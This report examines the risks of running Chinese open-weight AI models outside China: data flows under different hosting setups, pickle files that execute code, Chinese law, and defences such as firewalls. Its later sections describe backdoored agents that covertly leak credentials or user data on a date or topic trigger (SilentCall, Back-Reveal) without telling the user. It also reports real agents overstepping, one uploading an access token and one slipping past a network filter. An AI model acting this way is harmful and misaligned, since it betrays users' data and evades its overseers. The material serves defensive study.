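# Chinese AI models run outside China: hidden data flows, proof of origin and government policy

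## What is downloaded, and why its origin matters

Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish AI language models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, usually for free. Many businesses, universities and public bodies outside China now do this. The models cost little to run and perform fairly close to the best American ones, and users running them this way don't have to send any text to the developer. Some governments nevertheless treat a model's Chinese origin as a risk in itself. Whether they are right depends partly on what a downloaded model can do once it is running and on what the Chinese state could ask of the company that made it.

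### What the files contain

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data or full training code. The download is a folder of files, nearly all of it weights. DeepSeek-R1, which made its developer famous in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, so at one byte per weight the folder takes up about 670 gigabytes. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 0.6 billion weights and fits on a phone.

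The other files are small, but the model will not work properly without them. A configuration file lists the model's dimensions so software can arrange the numbers in the right layers. The tokenizer is a table for cutting text into numbered fragments, called tokens, and turning them back into text. The prompt template adds the markers used in training to show where each speaker starts and stops, and it can also add its own standing instructions. Some folders also include program code, typically because the model's design is too new for standard software to support.

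A file of weights cannot run or send data by itself. To get an answer, the user starts serving software, which loads the weights and runs the model. The software turns the prompt into tokens, then uses the weights in a long series of multiplications to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. None of these steps opens a network connection.

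The other files in the folder need more care. Older weight files often use a Python format called pickle, which can hold commands that run as the file loads; the newer safetensors format holds only numbers and their labels. Bundled code runs with whatever permissions the user gives it. The template can also do harm. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a weakness, disclosed by the firm Pillar Security in July 2025, that let attackers hide instructions in model files where most users and security tools would miss them. It affected 1.5 million commonly used files. Hugging Face, the American site where most developers publish open-weight models, declined to class it as a security issue. Fedasiuk also reports that another security firm, Protect AI, counted more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on the site. Both findings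 concern files that anyone can upload to a public website, and neither singles out Chinese developers. A company can deal with much of the problem by accepting only safetensors weight files, refusing bundled code and reading the template.

The common label "open source" is misleading because nobody can read a model's weights as they would source code. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional advisory commission, uses the label for China's whole approach to AI. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief, prefer "open-weight" and point out that many people reserve "open source" for models released with their training data and training code, which few are. The four Chinese model families they profile came with weights, architecture, code and a technical report. Users of ordinary open-source software can rebuild the program from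 its source code to check that the two match. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run, test and alter it, but cannot rebuild it, and so cannot check from the files alone what went into the training.

### Where the model runs, and what it is connected to

Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on machines the user owns or rents, without contacting the developer. With a hosted service, such as an app or a programming interface, the model runs on a provider's servers and the user has to send prompts there. The provider may be the developer in China or, because the weights are public, an American cloud company running the same model in Virginia.

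People say "we use DeepSeek" for all of these arrangements, which causes a lot of confusion. Fedasiuk warns that fragments of users' code and business plans end up in "systems accessible to China's security services", but later acknowledges that most users of China's open-weight models run them locally. The warning applies to the service hosted in China, not to a model running on the user's own server.

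A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model connected to software that carries out actions specified in the model's output, such as reading files or sending messages. The model makes a tool call by writing a short structured text, which might name a file to open, and the software executes it and returns the result. So a company that has cut a model off from its developer may still give it access to an email account.

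A derivative is a model made by further training, merging or compressing an existing one, and derivatives make a model's nationality harder to define. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by training other companies' models to imitate it, some from Alibaba's Qwen family and some from Meta's Llama family. The Llama-based versions therefore have a Chinese developer but an American base model. Conversely, Singapore's national AI programme chose a Chinese model, Qwen3, as the base for its flagship model.

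### The developers

The cloud subsidiary of Alibaba, a publicly traded company, makes Qwen, which covers the widest range of sizes and uses. The hedge fund High-Flyer spun out DeepSeek and funds it. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is a start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It grew out of Tsinghua University, and its investors include state entities as well as Alibaba and Tencent. The US Commerce Department has put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. MiniMax is another start-up of the same generation. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, so this list is incomplete.

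The licences are mostly permissive. In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 came out under the MIT licence. Both licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Moonshot's modified MIT licence for Kimi K2 requires attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

### How much use the models get

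Nobody knows how many organisations outside China run these models. Self-hosting a model leaves no record with its developer, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central source has complete data, so researchers count what they can observe.

Studies of how widely Chinese models are used mostly count downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 text-producing models on Hugging Face from November 2023. By March 2026, Chinese models had reached 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. A download here is any request to the site for a model's files, so the count is a poor measure of how many users a model has. A bank that fetches a model once and copies it to a thousand machines adds one download, while an automated test that fetches the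 same model every night adds hundreds a year. The count also excludes downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

Small models, those with under 10 billion weights, also make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as six rival organisations combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* likens the adoption of Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax to "a rounding error", while DeepSeek does surprisingly well among large models.

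Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports a newer and much larger figure: Alibaba says its models had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026. Rai compares this with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but the comparison is unreliable. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, and six months at that rate would be about 920 million. Downloads may have more than tripled, but it seems likelier that Alibaba counts more kinds of model and more sites than they did.

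Percentages vary just as much. Meinhardt and colleagues give Chinese developers 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share over the past year at 41%. Growth must explain some of that gap. But the site attributes about half of all its downloads to models from individuals and scattered groups with no clear country, and leaving out that half changes the Chinese share greatly.

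Counts of derivatives show which models people build on. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face figure of 151,448 from August 2026, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. Lambert and Brand exclude repackaged copies and anything with five downloads or fewer. They found that 69% of the remaining new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen. They rely on a tag that records the parent model, so nobody counts the adaptations of Qwen that firms keep in-house or publish without the tag.

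Another measure is the number of tokens, or units of text, that models process. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many hosted models, publishes a weekly ranking. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week*, it handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, of which Chinese models processed 111 trillion and American models 19 trillion. These national totals seem to cover only the nine most-used models, which leaves some 80 trillion tokens not attributed to any country. A single DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion, more than half of the Chinese total. Yicai Global adds that the data exclude developers' own interfaces, cloud platforms and models on users' premises. The ranking is therefore good evidence of what programmers like, but it provides almost no evidence about self-hosting.

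The country of origin is not always known either. In September 2026 a model called Space Bunny Alpha, from an anonymous developer, ranked third on OpenRouter within a week of appearing. 陈 (2026), in *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung*, reported speculation that MiniMax had built it, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter had confirmed this.

Some corporate users of Chinese models have been named, but there are no total figures. Alibaba's marketing cites HP and AstraZeneca as clients. In a joint investigation in 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee sought documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The committee found much of the American use "hard to track".

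### What Chinese law asks of a developer

Critics most often cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7, as translated in Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), obliges organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help, and Article 10 has them work both at home and abroad. The law predates today's language models and does not mention AI.

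Tanner reads China's National Intelligence Law broadly. The earlier Counterespionage Law required citizens to help stop foreign spies, and he argues that this one also requires them to help their own state gather intelligence. The law doesn't define "intelligence" and ties it to an idea of national security broad enough to include economics and technology. It gives no one an explicit right to refuse. Under Article 28, people who obstruct intelligence work can be detained for up to fifteen days or prosecuted, and the article doesn't distinguish obstructing from simply not helping. Before passing the law, legislators removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist but kept "organizations", and Tanner doubts that the change gives foreign businesses much relief.

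American official bodies and analysts tend to agree. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government office, warns that China's security laws require companies and citizens there to assist the security agencies, though it tells readers not to rely on its bulletin as legal analysis. CNA, an American research organisation, finds that the laws can in some cases make people liable for what they do outside China.

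The narrower reading of Article 7 starts from the words "according to law". Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect people's rights, Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, and Article 27 gives anyone the right to complain about them. Article 11 directs the agencies to collect information about conduct with a foreign connection that endangers China's security or interests. On this view, Article 7 is a general civic duty with no penalty of its own, not an order to spy on customers. Jeremy Daum, writing for China Law Translate in 2024, doubted that Article 7 was meant to require an active part in gathering information, but conceded that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist.

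Given that concession, both readings imply that a company in China would probably comply if an agency asked. The remaining dispute is over whether this statute is the reason.

If a company in Munich runs Qwen on its own servers, Alibaba does not hold the prompts and cannot hand them over, however broadly a court reads Article 7. It can hand over prompts sent to a service it hosts in China. For the self-hosted model, the state could still demand that Alibaba train something into the next release or tell an agency about a weakness in the current one. The broad reading of Article 7 has room for such demands, but the narrow reading has very little, since planting behaviour in a product is not collecting information about a threat. Fedasiuk, who applies the duty to AI developers, cites no case of an agency making such a demand, so this risk is an inference from the law and from what the state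 might want.

The content rules are different because they are a standing obligation that developers openly have to meet. China requires AI services to censor output that the authorities consider a threat to social stability. The main rules, interim measures in force since August 2023, apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not bind the company in Munich. But a developer with customers in China has to comply. It can filter answers at the service, with a filter that stays in China, or it can train the model to avoid certain subjects, and then anyone abroad who downloads the weights also gets that behaviour.

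State ownership varies by company. Z.ai has state investors. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support, and they describe government help for open models as mostly creating favourable conditions. Yet once DeepSeek became famous, the premier invited its founder to a government symposium, and reports followed that some of its executives faced travel restrictions. The state can evidently have power over a company without owning shares in it, and a state fund's investment is not evidence that anyone has tampered with a model.

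### Four different worries

People arguing about Chinese models tend to treat four worries as one, though each calls for different evidence and remedies. Fedasiuk's list of threats is slightly different. It includes weak safeguards, which make some Chinese models useful to criminals, but the people at risk are the criminals' victims, and a company does not avoid that risk by declining to run the model.

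One worry is that prompts, documents or logs will reach the developer and, through it, perhaps the Chinese state. Whether this happens depends on where the model runs and what it is connected to. The user controls both, and can monitor network traffic to see what is sent out.

Backdoors are harder to rule out. A backdoor is behaviour deliberately trained into a model that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. Self-hosting does not protect against backdoors, because the behaviour would be in the downloaded weights, and ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the trigger. Researchers have trained backdoors into their own models in the laboratory, which shows that backdoors are possible but not whether any released Chinese model has one.

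Political slant is also built into the weights, but anyone can check for it by asking a model about Taiwan or Tiananmen in several languages and comparing the answers with those of other models. How much it matters depends on the job. A slant on Taiwan hardly affects a model that sorts invoices, but it would be a serious fault in one that writes history lessons.

The last worry is dependence on a supplier, which would remain even if every model were clean. A downloaded copy keeps working and nobody can recall it, but it becomes outdated, and a company that has built its products around Qwen will want the next version. Alibaba and DeepSeek loosened their licences in 2025, but they or others could tighten them again. Meinhardt and colleagues see no guarantee that the Chinese government will keep supporting open release, and think a serious AI accident or security threat could bring quick restrictions.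 They also point out that a customer who gets an open model through a foreign company's cloud still depends on that company, as happens in parts of Africa where Huawei sells DeepSeek with its own services. An American developer could also stop publishing its weights, but Chinese models carry the added risk that the Chinese government could make all their developers stop at once.

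## Which data flows self-hosting stops

The worry about Chinese models that self-hosting reduces most is that prompts will reach the developer. Suppose an employee of the company in Munich pastes a customer's complaint, with the customer's name, address and account number, into a DeepSeek model and asks for a summary. The employee might be using DeepSeek's own app, a program that calls DeepSeek's programming interface (API), a copy of the model at an American cloud company, or a copy on the company's own servers. That choice determines where the customer's details go, even if the summary is the same each time.

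| Arrangement | Who can read the record | Where the record goes | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek, its group companies and its contractors | Servers in China | Chinese law, plus EU data protection law |
| DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek, and whoever runs the program that calls it | Servers in China, though the API terms name no place | Chinese law under the contract; EU law still binds the Munich company |
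| American cloud host | The host, within the limits of its contract | Usually a region the customer picks | EU law, plus American law for the host |
| The company's own servers | The company's own staff | The company's own machines | EU and German law |

### The developer's app

An employee who uses the app gives the record to DeepSeek itself. In its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) names its Hangzhou company as the controller, the party that decides how and why to use the data. DeepSeek stores the data in China for as long as the account exists, and sometimes longer. It may train its models on what people type, and may share the data with public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary.

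The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the app too, because DeepSeek offers it in German to people in Germany. The law has not protected users much. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had no convincing evidence that German users' data were as safe in China as in the EU. In May 2025 the commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app from German app stores. DeepSeek did not, so in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

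According to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*, a private user's data go straight to the Chinese company, with no European firm in between. But when an employee of the Munich company pastes in a customer's record, the company has sent someone else's data to China and has to answer for it.

South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek's app had been sending users' prompts to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine (The Express Tribune, 2025). MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025) identifies that company as an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* (Thomas, 2026) puts the number of Koreans affected at about 1.5 million over one month. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had sent the data to improve the user experience and had stopped sending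 prompts on 10 April 2025. There is good evidence that prompts reached a second company, but the claim that a Chinese intelligence agency has read any of them is still an inference from the law.

### The developer's programming interface

A program that calls the API sends the record to the same company, often with much more data. Each call includes the background material and earlier conversation that the model needs to answer, up to a limit that Fedasiuk puts at about 100,000 words for DeepSeek's V3. A program asking about one complaint could therefore send the customer's whole file.

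DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) leaves most of the responsibility with the customer. A company that builds a public product on the API needs its users' consent, or some other legal basis, to pass their personal data to DeepSeek. Mainland Chinese law governs disputes, and lawsuits go to the court with jurisdiction over DeepSeek's registered office. DeepSeek also caps its liability at what the customer spent over the previous twelve months. That cap can be very low, since by Thomas's figures the V4-Flash model costs $0.14 per million input tokens. The terms contain no commitment on where DeepSeek stores prompts or whether it trains on them, and DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover people whose data arrive through another company's product.

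Other developers promise more. Moonshot states in Kimi's *Data processing & security* that it does not train on data sent through its API, though customers cannot verify this. An automatic filter screens the data for prohibited content.

A Chinese developer's API can also run outside China. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes*, a customer can choose Frankfurt as the region and the EU as the processing area. Alibaba then stores the prompts in Frankfurt and runs the model inside the EU. If the customer picks "Global" processing instead, Alibaba still stores the prompts in Frankfurt but may run the model elsewhere. An earlier Alibaba Cloud page also listed an "International" mode that excluded mainland China, so "Global" presumably includes the mainland.

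Choosing Frankfurt makes it easier to comply with the EU's rules on sending data abroad, but Alibaba still holds the prompts. The Berlin commissioner objected to Chinese authorities' access to data held by Chinese companies, and storing the data in Germany may not remove that access.

### A host outside China

American cloud companies can run the same model without DeepSeek's involvement. Microsoft hosts models on its own servers and says the models have no connection to their developers while running. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says in *Data protection* that it copies each developer's software into accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see the prompts, answers or logs.

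DeepSeek can no longer access the Munich company's record, but the host has it. What the host keeps depends on the model and the settings. AWS's *Data retention* describes a default under which AWS may keep prompts to check for abuse, and a "none" setting under which it stores nothing. A third setting lets AWS share prompts with the model's developer. In mid-2026 only two models required this setting, both from Anthropic, an American developer. A customer can set the whole account to "none", and AWS will then block any model that requires data retention.

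Customers also need to check where their data is stored and processed. Microsoft keeps stored data in the customer's chosen geography, but a "global" deployment may process prompts at any Microsoft data centre. American courts can also order an American host to produce data it stores in Europe.

The developer may still learn who its users are. Under Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the Model Catalog*, Microsoft may give a model's publisher the customer's contact details and the volume of use, though not the prompts.

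All this assumes the company knows who hosts the model. Fedasiuk reports that start-ups commonly send their users' queries to servers in China to save money. Someone buying an AI assistant from a firm in California may be using DeepSeek's API without knowing it, and should ask the firm where the model runs.

### The company's own servers

If the model runs on a machine in the company's own building, the prompt travels from the employee's computer to that machine, and the response comes back. Thomas, writing about the UK GDPR, points out that this involves no international transfer, so the rules on transfers do not apply. The developer's nationality makes no difference. The company still has to secure the machine, control who can use it and account for what it does with customers' data. If it rents the machine, the owner of the data centre handles the data on its behalf, and the company needs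 a contract for that.

This level of privacy is expensive. Thomas estimates that a server with eight high-end graphics processors, the usual minimum for the largest models, costs about $11,680 a month to rent. The same money would buy about 41 billion tokens of output from DeepSeek's V4-Flash API. Smaller models run on a single workstation, but anyone who needs a large one and mainly wants to save money will probably choose a host.

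Some work does need this much privacy. Thomas describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in it disclosed in July 2026. Its staff first tried to analyse the attacker's logs with commercial models, but safety filters blocked the real attack code in the logs. They switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so neither the logs nor the stolen passwords in them had to leave the company.

### The exposed DeepSeek database

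An accident at DeepSeek shows what can happen to a prompt on someone else's servers. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz checked which DeepSeek computers anyone could reach from the internet. They found about thirty web addresses, two of which had unusual open ports that led to a database with no password.

The researchers could run any query from a web browser. They listed the tables and found one with more than a million log entries, starting on 6 January. The entries included users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz thought an attacker might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server, but did not test this. Fortune (2025) reported that the search had taken "minutes". DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz told it, and nobody has said publicly whether anyone else had accessed it before Wiz did.

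If the employee in Munich had used the app that month, the customer's complaint could have been in those logs. A company running R1 on its own servers had no data in them. An American host could make the same mistake. A self-hosting company can also leave its logs open to the internet, but it can check for that or keep no logs.

### Files that run code when they load

On the company's own servers, the weights sit alongside programs that can open network connections. Some model files, mainly those in the older pickle format mentioned earlier, can also start a program themselves.

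A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a saved Python object. One instruction fetches a Python function by name, and another runs that function on inputs given in the file. A legitimate model file uses these to rebuild the model's tables of numbers. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can use the same two instructions to fetch the function that runs system commands and pass it a command. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model produces any text. The malicious example in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) contains a command to delete everything on the disk, but a command to upload the disk's contents would work just as well.

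A safetensors file has no such instructions, only an index giving the name, size and position of each table, followed by the numbers. GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on laptops, also holds only data.

Pickle files are still common. Qin and colleagues found them in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM had all published some, so a pickle file is not a sign of bad intent.

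Hugging Face scans these files and labels the risky ones, but scanners can miss malicious files and flag harmless ones. Its scanner, PickleScan, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in Qin and colleagues' tests. PickleScan and two rivals also failed to scan any of a set of malicious files packed in a way that ordinary model software could still open. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. Those 92 files use known kinds of attack, so the scanner might still miss a new kind.

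Refusing pickle files is simpler. The company can keep only the safetensors weight files, delete any that end in .bin, .pt, .pth or .pkl, and set the software to accept no other weight format. If the model still loads, it did not need a pickle file. The main Chinese developers already publish their large language models as safetensors, so the company rarely loses anything by doing this.

### Custom code that the user must approve

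Some newer model designs come with Python code that runs only if the user allows it, typically by turning on a setting called trust_remote_code. The code can then use the network like any other program the user starts.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found about 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model-sharing sites. It uses DeepSeek-R1, whose folder includes a Python file describing the model's configuration, to illustrate the problem. The paper does not suggest that this file is harmful, but a user who leaves the setting on also agrees to run whatever version of it the software downloads next.

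The remedy is to leave the setting off. A model that needs the custom code will then fail to load and show an error, so a model that starts normally has run none of it. Popular designs usually get built-in support in serving software soon after release, so waiting a few weeks is often enough. A company that cannot wait should have someone read the code, which is far shorter than the weights and, unlike them, readable. It should then pin the version, which means setting the software to load only the revision that person read.

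### Usage reports from serving software

Serving software can contact outside servers even when every model file is clean. vLLM, a widely used serving program, sends usage reports to its maintainers by default. The example in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* lists the cloud provider, the type and number of processors, the amount of memory, the software version and the model's general design. It contains no prompts or answers, but the maintainers could learn from such a report that somebody is running a Qwen-type model on two Nvidia processors.

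Hugging Face's own serving program also reports on the hardware, and the example in its *text-generation-inference documentation* includes the temperature of the graphics processor. The program can also send stack traces, which are records of where in the program an error occurred. It is harder to be sure what these contain, because their contents depend on the error. Hugging Face's training library, TRL, sends a short message each time someone sets up a training run, according to *Usage Stats Collection*.

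None of these reports goes to the Chinese developer of the model. A company that has told its customers that no data leaves its premises should still turn them off. For vLLM, this means setting VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS to 1 before starting the program. vLLM keeps a copy of what it collects in a file on the user's machine, so an administrator can read what it has been sending and check that new entries have stopped.

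vLLM can still contact Hugging Face for model files after its reporting is turned off. The sample command in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* disables reporting but allows this contact by setting HF_HUB_OFFLINE to 0. Setting it to 1 prevents this.

### Blocking outbound traffic

Settings like these work only if the software follows them, and a company may not find them all. A firewall that blocks every outgoing connection from the model's machine makes up for any settings the company misses. The machine can still accept prompts from the company's own computers and reply to them. As Thomas notes, a downloaded model works just as well with no internet connection.

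With the machine's internet access blocked, someone has to download the model on another machine, check it there and copy it across. The firewall should also block DNS lookups, since a program can hide data in the domain names it looks up. To test the block, an administrator can log in to the machine and try to fetch an outside web page. The attempt should fail while the model goes on answering prompts. The firewall's log then shows whether anything else on the machine has tried to connect to the internet.

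The same advice applies to rented machines. Microsoft warns that it has not scanned every model in its catalogue for ways to leak data, and suggests putting deployments inside a virtual network, which can restrict outgoing traffic. For prominent models such as DeepSeek R1, it also has experts take the software apart, but it admits that no scan can detect everything.

### Altered copies from someone else

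A company can take all these precautions with a file that DeepSeek never made. Anyone can download a model, change it and upload the changed version under a similar name. Many of these copies are useful, such as compressed ones that fit on a laptop. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that dozens of copies can appear soon after a major release. Some uploads use the name of a model that was never released. Thomas warned in August 2026 that DeepSeek had never released a model called R2, so anything offered under that name was unofficial.

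Siddiq and colleagues describe several ways harmful code can reach a user. An attacker can add it to a copy of a model and advertise the copy as an improved version. An attacker who steals a developer's password can put it in the official repository, where people are much more likely to trust it. It can also come from a compromised download server or a tampered copy saved on the user's disk.

Attackers have uploaded malicious model files. *ShadowPickle* (2026), a paper on evading model scanners, cites press reports of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and of others in February 2025 that used deliberately broken pickle files to avoid detection. Siddiq and colleagues add that attackers have used pickle models to steal passwords and take remote control of machines. No such attack is known to have involved official files from a major Chinese developer. Thomas looked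 for a case and had found none by 6 August 2026.

The 352,000 "suspicious" files that Fedasiuk mentions are not a count of attacks, because scanners also flag harmless files. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the popular pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey "unsafe". The team ran scanners on files with that label and judged every alarm to be false. The most downloaded of the 21 belonged to BoltzGen, a tool for designing proteins.

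To avoid altered copies, a company should download the model from the developer's official account and pin the version, so that its software keeps requesting the same files even if someone later takes over the account. Pinning doesn't help if the copy was already altered. The company can check whether its copy is identical to the official release by comparing the files' hashes (short codes calculated from their contents) with the ones the developer publishes.

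Compressed versions are harder to check this way because compression changes the weights. An organization can avoid this problem by compressing the official weights itself, which takes hours for most models.

### Whether weights can send data home

A model's weights cannot send data to China on their own, because they are only stored numbers. This is as true of DeepSeek's weights as of Meta's. Jason Martin, a researcher at the security firm HiddenLayer, told Gradient Flow that a model installed on a company's premises will not transmit data to China by itself.

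Malware can be hidden in a model's weights, but it does nothing until another program extracts and runs it. *PickleBall* (2025), a study of safer ways to load pickle files, cites research called EvilModel 2.0 that stores pieces of a malicious program in the weights. An attacker using this method still needs a pickle file, custom code or another way to run a program on the machine.

If the Munich company runs the model on its own servers, the claim is true as long as the weights are in a data-only format, no unchecked custom code runs and the firewall blocks outgoing traffic, because the customer's record then has no route to DeepSeek. If the company uses an American host, the record also does not reach DeepSeek, provided the host keeps to its contract. The claim does not apply to DeepSeek's own app or API, which send the prompt to DeepSeek.

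Even on a company's own servers, the claim that data stays in-house applies only to a model whose answers go to a person as text. If the company turns the model into an agent that can send email or open web pages, a tool call can send a customer's record out through a connection the company has allowed.

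## How a self-hosted agent can send data out

Suppose the company in Munich connects its self-hosted Qwen model to its customer database and an email account, so that the model can answer complaints as well as summarise them. When a complaint comes in, the model writes a tool call with the name of the database and a customer number. The surrounding software looks up the record and adds it to the model's input. The model then writes another tool call with an email address and a reply, and the software sends the message.

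A model's weights cannot open a network connection, but the software that runs the agent can, and it carries out any properly formed tool call with whatever permissions the company has given it. If an agent that answers customers by email produces a call containing a stranger's address and a customer's account number, the software emails the account number to the stranger. Blocking all outbound traffic would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from answering customers. Any other connection the agent uses for its work can also carry data out, including web searches, cloud storage and code repositories.

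The data goes to whoever controls the address in the tool call, who need not be the model's developer or anyone in China. If the model has a backdoor, that person is probably whoever planted it. In agent hijacking, the recipient is an outsider who hid instructions in something the agent reads, such as the complaint.

Sometimes no attacker is involved, as in two cases with models that were not Chinese. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster because it went too far in trying to finish a task. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on isolating coding agents, recounts a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026. One of OpenAI's research agents had reached an outside chatbot from a restricted training environment through a path that the network filter did not cover.

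### The conditions for a leak

A backdoored agent can leak data only if it can reach a secret, a tool runs without anyone confirming the call, and there is a route out of the machine. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) lists these three conditions for its own attack.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns that an agent is at risk from hijacking when it combines private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A backdoor does not need the untrusted content, because the harmful behaviour is already in the model's weights. An agent that reads only its company's own documents is therefore fairly safe from hijacking, but a backdoored model could still send those documents out.

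Many useful agents meet all three conditions. The secret can be a customer's record as well as a password. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agents' code, points out that agents have good reasons to use the network, such as installing software or reading documentation.

People who are asked to confirm each tool call soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case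 for its own automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. Even so, a company should not rely on confirmation to stop a leak.

### SilentCall

Two laboratory studies from 2026 show what a backdoored agent can do when these conditions hold. In the later one, *SilentCall* (September 2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues altered two of Alibaba's smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The altered models worked normally until the date in their instructions reached 2026. From then on, they still did what the user asked, but made an extra tool call to send the user's credentials to an outside storage address. The address did not exist, and the team ran nothing against a real system.

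The team made six altered versions and gave each one 1,000 requests with the 2026 date. Every version made the leaking call on at least 99.6% of those requests, and on at most 0.6% of requests with an earlier date. The original Qwen models never made the call.

In the main test, none of the replies to the user mentioned the extra call, so someone who read only the agent's account of its work would have had no warning. The original models mentioned the call in more than 90% of their replies when the team showed them the same call and its result.

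Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the changes either. Across 18 of them, the altered 8B models scored within a point of the original on average. The altered 4B models scored about six points lower, but a comparison model that the team trained only on harmless examples dropped by about seven. The four tests that measure truthfulness, bias and safe behaviour also could not distinguish the altered models from the harmless one.

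Three other checks did catch the backdoor:

- A monitor that inspected every tool call before the software ran it caught every leaking call in the test. The user needs no access to the weights for this.
- Running the models on ordinary requests with the randomness turned up made the leaking call slip out 2–4% of the time at the highest setting. The harmless comparison model never produced it in 12,000 trials. The team recognised the call because they already knew what it looked like, which a real user would not.
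- Comparing the weights with the original's showed that the altered models had moved further than the harmless one. This requires training a harmless model by the same method for comparison, so it suits a site like Hugging Face better than the company in Munich.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested one data-leaking command and one trigger on two small models from the same family. How well these checks would work on a different backdoor is still unknown.

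### Back-Reveal

In the earlier study, *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, from April, Zhang and Pei (2026) altered a wider range of models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the 12-billion-weight Mistral-Nemo from France's Mistral and the American firm Nvidia, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Their attack, Back-Reveal, used a topic as its trigger rather than a date. When a question contained certain words, such as the name of a dementia drug, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it to a server run by the attacker. The user data were synthetic, and the tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

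The backdoor fired on more than 94% of triggered questions in every configuration. When the trigger was a single word, it also fired on about 1% of unrelated questions. Requiring two or more trigger words cut that to 0.3% or less. Scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, fell by less than 1%.

Zhang and Pei also tested two filters that companies put around language models, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. Neither stopped the leak. In the tests, both were set up to check the text that searches returned, but the user's data left in the outgoing request.

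More data can leak as a conversation continues, because the attacker's server can return text that leads the user to reveal more. Zhang and Pei estimate that a fully cooperative user would lose about eight of ten personal details in five turns. If the chance that the user carried on and the trigger persisted were only one in four at each turn, the user would lose less than one detail. They calculated both figures from the measured firing rates rather than by observing real users.

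### Altered copies and original releases

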